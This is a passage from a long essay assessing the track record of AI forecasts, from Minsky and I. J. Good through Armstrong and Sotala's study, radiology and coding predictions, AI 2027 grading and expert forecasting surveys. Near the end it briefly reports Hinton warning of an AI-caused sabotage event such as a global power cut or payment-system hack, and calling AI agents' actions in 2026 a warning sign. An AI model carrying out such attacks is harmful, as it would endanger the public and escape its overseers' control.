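Minsky was nevertheless an optimist. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years. But Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977, or of Minsky endorsing it before 1981. Minsky's 1967 book is better evidence than *Life* that he expected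 too much.

I. J. Good made several forecasts, so they are better evidence of a habit of mind than a single forecast would be. In 1959 he guessed that if people built a really useful artificial brain within a century, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he put the explosion in machine intelligence at 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. In those eight years his date moved 16 years later. The ranges he gave in 1959 and 1970 have both ended without such a machine, though he didn't say how sure he was of either.

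### Critics, cuts and a second boom

Several well-informed people disagreed with the optimists at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was "almost completely false". Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it was possible. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as that computer. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, was unmoved and asked how long he would have to wait.

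Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer. He imagined one in which components worked in groups and no single component had a simple job, which fairly describes the neural networks behind today's language models. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In the same article he warned that predictions about technology are more often far too conservative.

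The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial criticism in a 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He criticized the standard method of the time, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for handling symbols. He often said that some ability was impossible for "a digital computer", but he clarified elsewhere that he meant a computer programmed in this way. The narrower claim has held up much better than the broader one. AI researchers rarely answered him, and they often misrepresented him when they did. Muehlhauser expected a poor critique but came to think that Dreyfus had been largely right, for roughly the right reasons.

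Muehlhauser also asked himself whether he would have believed the hype. He thinks he might well have after fewer than 15 hours of study spent mostly with optimists, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours. He acknowledges that this is a guess made with hindsight.

Funders lost patience at different times. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one. The government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation. In 1973 James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government, which relied on it to end support for AI research in all but two universities. DARPA, the American military research agency, cut its AI funding at around the same time. Some histories call this period the first AI winter. Others don't describe a winter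 at all, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

Expert systems, which capture how human specialists make decisions in one narrow task, drove that boom. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

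AI researchers themselves warned about high expectations during the 1980s boom. In 1982, Patrick Winston said he feared that romantic expectations would lead to great disappointment, "as happened before". At a 1984 panel, near the boom's peak, Drew McDermott said that expectations might be too high and urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI winter", a term that originated there.

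### Did researchers always oversell AI?

Muehlhauser places the peak of hype about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973. He finds that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was, and few discussed it as something that might happen within decades. He reports that a search for published individual predictions of human-level AI found only three made between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

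He concludes that the hype of the 1980s was mainly about useful products for narrow tasks. This weakens the claim that experts have promised human-level AI continuously since the 1950s. But the industry may still have oversold those products, and McDermott evidently thought people expected too much of them.

Even during the first period, the famous optimists were not typical. Most early publications on AI contained no predictions about how fast the field would move, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27 percent expected this within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50.

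Nearly three-quarters of these specialists therefore gave a later date than a twenty-year forecast like Simon's. But the survey also shows that overestimation wasn't limited to a few famous people. Fifty years from 1972 was 2022, so roughly three in five respondents chose a period that has now passed without AI at the level Michie described. They were wrong by less than the famous optimists, and most of their forecasts took much longer to fail. Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident they were, so his survey can't measure their calibration.

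### The study of 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to count predictions rather than rely on anecdotes. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature from 1950 onward and collected 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if the forecaster gave it a 50 percent chance. If a forecaster had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it.

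Some of these decisions could move a forecast by decades. Someone who said in 1965 that a machine would arrive "this century" might have meant a range centered on 1982 or a deadline of 2000. Armstrong read extracts from the originals to settle such cases.

The predictions varied widely, often by fifty years. Most commonly, forecasters expected AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after they made the prediction. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) fell in this range, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 percent). They also found little support for the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

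A date that always stays about 20 years away looks like clear evidence of bias, yet a sensible forecaster could give the same answer for decades. Suppose she thinks that human-level AI depends on a discovery with a 3.4 percent chance of happening in any year. The chance that nobody has made it after t years is

0.966^t

which falls to one half at 20 years. Each year without the discovery leaves her where she started, and she again gives even odds for the next 20 years. This defence weakens as time passes. If her estimate had been right in 1957, the chance of still having no such AI in 2012 would have been 0.966^55, or about 15 percent. The long wait therefore counts against the 20-year estimate, but it falls well short of refuting it.

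Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion was that expert predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts and from past failures. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, showed that the comparison with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. The public dataset had no column for who was an expert, but it had one for how each forecaster had reached a prediction. One entry in that column was "expert authority", which seems to mean relying on an expert's unexplained judgement. 62 predictions had that label, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had classed as expert.

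An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated what experts had told him could count as an expert. Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, was counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and three others were counted as both, because they had explained their reasoning only some of the time. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

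Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters using an edited version of the data. The table shows the percentage of each group's predictions that AI would arrive in 10 to 25 years, and the percentage that it would take more than 75 years.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
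| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

People who worked specifically on AGI were the most optimistic, and people outside all three specialist groups were the most pessimistic. The samples are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the data don't support the idea that experts and outsiders make the same predictions. They also don't show that the experts were more accurate.

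The comparison with past failures doesn't depend on the faulty column, but it relies on only 15 predictions that had failed by 2012. A prediction could fail by then only if its date had already passed, so the failures could include few distant dates, regardless of the forecasters' skill. For example, someone who predicted in 1960 that AI would take a century could not yet be wrong.

The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from an edited version of the collection and found that 46 came from three sources: only five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection had links to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews. Researchers who began in other circles might have found a different pattern.

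Sarma and colleagues' 2026 review of AGI forecasting still quoted the "indistinguishable" finding a decade after the correction, in a chapter on the limits of such forecasts. They were more careful with the 15-to-25-year pattern, which they described as based on a limited dataset.

Armstrong and Sotala had a better argument for doubting experts, which the error does not affect. Research on expert judgement finds that experts do best when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasters of human-level AI have neither advantage. Some, including Kurzweil, also predict intermediate steps, and Armstrong and Sotala recommended checking those predictions.

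## How have dated promises from the deep-learning era turned out?

Around 2012, neural networks trained on large datasets began to win image-recognition contests. Since then, people have made many predictions about AI that were due to come true within months or years. Most concern steps on the way to AGI, such as reading medical scans or writing software, so they can be checked in the way Armstrong and Sotala recommended.

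### Twelve dated claims

Each claim in the table below has a named source and a deadline. The claims cover jobs, products, test scores, revenue and data centres, and include one forecast by a sceptic and one that proved too cautious. They are not a random sample, because famous people's failed predictions are easier to find than modest forecasts that came true. The share of hits in the table therefore can't show how often such claims succeed.

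Seven of the claims come from *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor's annual blog post grading old predictions and collecting new ones. The New Republic quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls Musk's promise about robotaxis in *Promises are cheap*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the scenario he later co-wrote.

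| Source and date | Claim | Deadline | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Accuracy in reading scans | Missed; much closer by 2026 |
| Musk, 2019 | A million robotaxis | 2020 | Number in service | Missed |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI first beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | 2025 | Date of the first win | Missed: it happened in late 2022 |
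| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Taylor's judgement | Mostly false |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Share of code | Missed |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | Mid-2025 | Best actual score | Missed: 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Leading AI company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | End of 2025 | OpenAI's revenue | Hit: about $20 billion |
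| Marcus, 2025 | "No single system will solve more than 4" of an agreed set of tasks | End of 2025 | Taylor's judgement | Hit |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models can "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Length of task completed half the time | Hit, at a 50% success rate |
| Peter Wildeford, 2025 | "very likely" that "fully operational 1GW data centers" exist | Mid-2026 | Largest operating site | Narrowly missed |
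| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | "smarter than any human at anything" | Open |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Nobel-level ability in most disciplines | Open |

Three of the ten claims whose deadlines have passed came true. Six of the seven failures overestimated the pace of progress, and the other, Kokotajlo's forecast about Diplomacy, underestimated it.

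Whether Schrittwieser's prediction counts as correct depends on how reliable a system has to be. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, put this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but Schrittwieser's prediction required only eight. An employer who wanted work done correctly four times in five would need a stricter test.

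Wildeford was only slightly wrong. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* listed the biggest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, 5 percent short of a gigawatt. It is correct to count both this forecast and Musk's million robotaxis as failures, but we can learn little from that about how good either forecaster's judgement was.

### Radiologists

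Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now" and that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He then added, "It might be 10 years", a hedge that people often leave out. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers how confident Hinton was and says nobody on stage objected.

Gans separates Hinton's statement into a prediction that AI would take over diagnosing from images and advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on medical law, insurance and how radiologists spend their day, which were outside it. Later accounts often merge the two. Knowable Magazine (2026) says Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years, although he had said only that deep learning would "do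 better". But his advice encouraged that reading, because it makes little sense unless machines were about to take over most of the job.

The prediction came true almost at once for single findings. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, as Deena Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But most later models answer one question about one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover even part of a day's work. Their accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points in tests on data from other hospitals.

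Good test results had misled hospitals before. American regulators approved software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74 percent of mammograms. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics. After seven of the clinics adopted such software, their doctors ordered 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. A 2004 experiment suggests one reason. Specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers in a set of films, while a second group who read the same films without them found 68 percent. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film was safe if the software hadn't marked anything on it.

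In September 2026, two months before Hinton's ten years ran out, Alibaba's DAMO Academy and its partners published RADAR, a much broader model that checks CT scans for 146 findings in 18 abdominal organs. Qazinform's *Alibaba’s AI detects cancer from CT scans* reports an average "area under the curve" of 0.913 on nearly 40,000 examinations. Given one patient with a condition and one without, the model would therefore rate the first as more likely to have it about 91 percent of the time.

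The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) reports in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) that RADAR did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 institutions when the model and the radiologists each judged the scans of 300 patients. The three who did slightly better than the model were all senior. Radiologists in hospitals also use symptoms, medical history and laboratory results, and RADAR's developers say it is for "research purposes only" until they have done clinical studies. For abdominal CT scans, then, Hinton's ten-year prediction was close to right under test conditions, but his five-year prediction was wrong.

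His advice turned out much worse. American radiology residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and by Mousa's figures the average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48 percent more than in 2015. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a higher average of $571,000. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

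Some evidence used against Hinton is weaker. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than its size would suggest. But technologists perform scans rather than interpret them, so Hinton's prediction wasn't about them. O'Donnell and Jones also work for organisations that run training programmes for health workers.

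Radiologists are still in demand partly because reading scans is only part of their job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that work and nothing else changed, each scan would need 64 percent as much of a radiologist's time, and the number of scans would have to grow by about 56 percent to keep everyone employed. Between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with faster digital systems, imaging per insured American patient grew by 60 percent. The 36 percent figure may be out of date, though. One of Mousa's readers pointed out that many radiologists now read scans remotely and have almost no contact with patients.

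Regulators and insurers have also kept doctors involved. In the United States, developers of software that works without a doctor must show that it will reject scans it can't handle, such as blurry ones. Many malpractice policies cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

Hinton conceded in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Gans argues that radiologists were the canary in the coal mine, and that their survival should make us more confident that AI will not displace people. But licensing laws and malpractice insurers help protect radiologists' jobs. Programmers don't have this protection, so software is a better test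 of what happens when employers are free to adopt AI quickly.

### Code written by AI

Amodei expected his prediction about code to come true within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. In the sentence Taylor quotes, Amodei does not say whose code he meant. The reading most favourable to him is that he meant Anthropic's own code, since the company makes a leading coding tool and its staff have good reason to use it.

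*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, states that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. By that count, Amodei's prediction was at least eight months late at Anthropic, and the share may still have been below 90 percent. He was right that it would rise very fast, and a forecast of 20 percent by mid-2026 would have been much further off.

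The share of lines of code that AI writes is a weak measure of how much work it does. Suppose a programmer keeps writing 100 lines a day while an AI adds 400 lines of tests and routine code that she would never have written. AI then writes 80 percent of the lines but replaces none of her work. Even when AI writes lines that she would otherwise have written, typing them was only part of her job. If writing code took 30 percent of her time and AI did nine-tenths of it, with no extra checking, she would save 27 percent of her time and could do about 1.4 times as much (1/0.73).

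If writing 80 percent of the lines of code meant doing 80 percent of the labour, AI would make Anthropic's programmers five times as productive. AI Futures Project cites lower estimates of AI's effect on coding speed, ranging from 1.04 times in a METR study to four times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thinks its own estimate is biased downwards.

Taylor judged Amodei's prediction false "in the relevant sense", and she doesn't consider the number of lines of code relevant. Zuckerberg worded a similar prediction more carefully in 2025. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on its own coding agents, and said he didn't mean autocomplete. Outsiders would still need Meta's count to check the prediction.

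### How typical are the failures?

Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025 made between 2023 and 2025. She marked one correct, one partially correct and ten false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI progress. The tenth was her own 2023 prediction that AI would still fail at some word puzzle that people find easy, and she later concluded that she had underestimated progress.

The nine varied greatly in how wrong they were. One forecaster expected a model as good as OpenAI's o3 to fit on modest hardware by the third quarter of 2025, and a comparable one arrived in the fourth. Another expected a score of 75 percent by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge, but the best result Taylor found was 37.2 percent. A third thought six more months of work on an agent called Manus would let it replace half of all white-collar jobs.

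Only one of the twelve forecasters, Aidan McLau, stated a probability. He gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium problems in 2025. None did, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have received for saying 50 percent. We can count the other eleven forecasters' errors but can't measure their overprecision.

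Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample and warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Her results are good evidence that notable short-term predictions tend to overestimate progress, but much weaker evidence that people who work on AI generally do.

A fixed yearly list avoids part of this problem because failed predictions stay on it. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following year and later grades them all. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its authors grade their own predictions and choose how difficult to make them, so the 48 percent hit rate can't be compared directly with Taylor's results. But it suggests that failure is less widespread than her list implies.

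In the same record, the predictions that failed were usually too early. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This had not happened by the 2019 deadline, but chips were central to American export controls by 2022. A 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model was also too early. The worst recent miss underestimated investment in humanoid robots, which was predicted to fade but did not.

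### How the *AI 2027* scenario was graded

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to measure how far behind schedule the world was. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explained that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, meaning the date Kokotajlo thought equally likely to prove too early or too late. The authors did not all share this median. Lifland's own median for an AI that could outdo the best programmers was 2030, and Astral Codex Ten introduced the scenario with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

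In early 2026 the authors compared 15 of the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. For each, they estimated how fast the real quantity had moved relative to the scenario, with 100 percent meaning on schedule and 50 percent meaning half as fast. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent, which they summarised as roughly 65 percent. This figure measures the pace of change, not the share of predictions that came true.

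*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start of the advance to December 2027. The same calculation moves the end from December 2027 to May 2029. The scenario's authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the whole period back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. All these dates assume that events will follow the scenario's course and differ only in speed.

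Grades for individual predictions varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than the scenario had predicted, but scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 2.5 percentage points by mid-2025, compared with a predicted 13. The length of coding tasks AI could complete earns a grade of 0.66 against the originally published graph, which contained an error, and 1.04 against a corrected run of the model. I think 0.66 is the fairer grade for the public prediction, because readers in April 2025 saw the original graph.

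The result also depends on the choice of average. Taking the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The authors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they considered less informative than what AI could do. Their lowest grade, 17 percent, was for how much AI speeds up research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this grade was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the starting point.

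By August 2026 the authors estimated that the pace of progress was 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. They had also changed their method, dropping older predictions that included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of the scenario's clearest misses. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the change in which predictions were counted. They also judged the mid-2026 section a miss because it predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects, and nothing of the kind seemed to have happened.

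The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its timelines lengthened during 2025, but its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. By August its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. Unlike Musk's repeated postponements, these revisions are what we would expect from people responding to evidence.

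Kokotajlo has become a little more confident because three ways of estimating the date, based on task length, coding speed and revenue, now give similar answers. This is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three. They admit that they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views. Their August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, a missed date will not show that the forecast was wrong.

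### Claims still open

Musk promised digital superintelligence "for sure" by the end of 2026. As of late November, about five weeks remain, but he had already pushed the date back by September. If "for sure" means 99 percent, missing the original date would give him a Brier score of 0.98, almost the worst possible. His promised date for robotaxis has slipped from 2020 to 2026, and Marcus predicted in February that he would miss the new date too.

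Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's AI division, expected AI to be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026, which no finite test could confirm. Anthropic's forecast for late 2026 or early 2027 is easier to check because it lists several abilities, such as using any software interface that a person can and reasoning through tasks that take weeks. It also includes matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, and people would probably still argue over whether a system had done that.

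Hinton made another dated prediction in November 2026, when he told the Guardian that AI's "Chernobyl" might come that year or the next, according to 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). His examples were a worldwide power cut caused by an AI attack and a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. Everyone would recognise either event, but Hinton, like Musk in 2025, said only that it might happen.

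Sceptics can be just as vague. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a blog post from 2025, predicts that "nothing particularly scary" will happen by the end of 2027. Hinton already thinks the actions of AI agents in the summer of 2026 were a warning comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, so he and a sceptic could look at the same events and each claim to be right.

### Direction, date or breadth?

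Hinton's defence that he had the timing wrong but not the direction would excuse most of the failures above. He was right about the direction, but that doesn't deserve much credit, because AI improved on nearly every test between 2016 and 2026 and anyone who predicted only that it would get better was right. The State of AI Report judges its own early predictions more strictly, on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

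The few forecasts that got the direction wrong were mostly about how people and institutions would behave. They include the forecasts about humanoid investment and China's AI projects, and Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of a rise in AI propaganda, which did not happen. The State of AI Report scored its own predictions from 2018 to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, at 75 percent on industry but only 38 percent on investment and geopolitics.

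Predictions that get the date wrong are far more common, and the delays range from months for data centres and code to years for reading scans. Predictions that overstate the range of tasks AI can do are easy to mistake for these. By the end of 2025 AI could outdo any person at some tasks but failed at others that most people manage, so Taylor found Musk's "smarter than any single human" hard to grade. Such a claim may eventually come true, but the first mistake was to treat success at some tasks as evidence about all of them.

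The same fault was the main problem with Hinton's advice. If RADAR had appeared in 2021, on his original schedule, and worked as well in hospitals as in tests, radiologists would still have had the other 64 percent of their work to do.

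## Have more cautious forecasters been more accurate?

People who set early dates for AI have usually been wrong, but careful forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests. In the best-documented case, the more cautious group was less accurate. Forecasts of AI's wider effects have erred in both directions.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the contest had four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and written arguments that improved other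 people's predictions. Participants made their last forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to four AI results, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
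| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups forecast the Olympiad question poorly, though the experts did better. On that question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

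All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. It was still a large surprise. The superforecasters gave the least likely of the four results a 2.3 percent chance, and the chance of all four happening can't be higher than that.

But the same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were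 about equally accurate.

Individually, members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than their individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison covers questions about weapons and energy as well as AI, so it doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the Olympiad result.

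The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust most, but they found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. A harder test of the two groups will come in 2030, when the institute checks whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

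An older set of forecasts had a similar pattern. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that all these measures had much to do with AI. For example, the list of the world's fastest supercomputers consists largely of machines that run scientific simulations.

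### The expert panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in November 2024 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

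In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. To qualify, a commercial system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. If it did happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065.

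The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving at all, which they gave an 80 percent chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of that, or 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent in about 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, but their median date under the same condition was 2047, so they were slightly less cautious than the experts on this question.

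AI models have already nearly reached one of the panel's shorter-term forecasts. The institute asked what METR's measure of task length, at an 80 percent success rate, would be for the best AI model at the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3.1 hours.

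The experts also gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks at this success rate by 2030. Task length would have to double every seven months to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, but only about once every three years to go from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030. The two medians may reflect different people's reasoning, but together they imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026. The superforecasters' median for eight-hour tasks was 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

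A forecast from late 2025 failed even sooner, though the evidence for that failure is less clear. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the relevant set had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one. Each problem adds nearly seven percentage points to the score, so a forecast can look years out of date if a model solves three more problems than expected.

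### What did the panel mean by 23 percent?

The panel's most quotable result came from a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of this scenario. But the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute had asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

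These numbers can differ widely. Suppose a panel member gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. If it happens, she expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 20 percent to choose it anyway. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36 percent

The institute scores answers by their squared error, so her best answer is 36 percent, even though she thinks rapid progress has only a 23 percent chance. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20 percent. Most respondents probably did not make this calculation, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question, so it is unclear what the average answer of 23 percent means.

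The institute corrected its wording but defended the design, because in 2030 it can count the panel's votes even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. It also noted that its main findings rested on other evidence, and titotal agreed that one flawed question did not discredit the rest. He suggested asking for both the person's own probability and a prediction that the institute could score.

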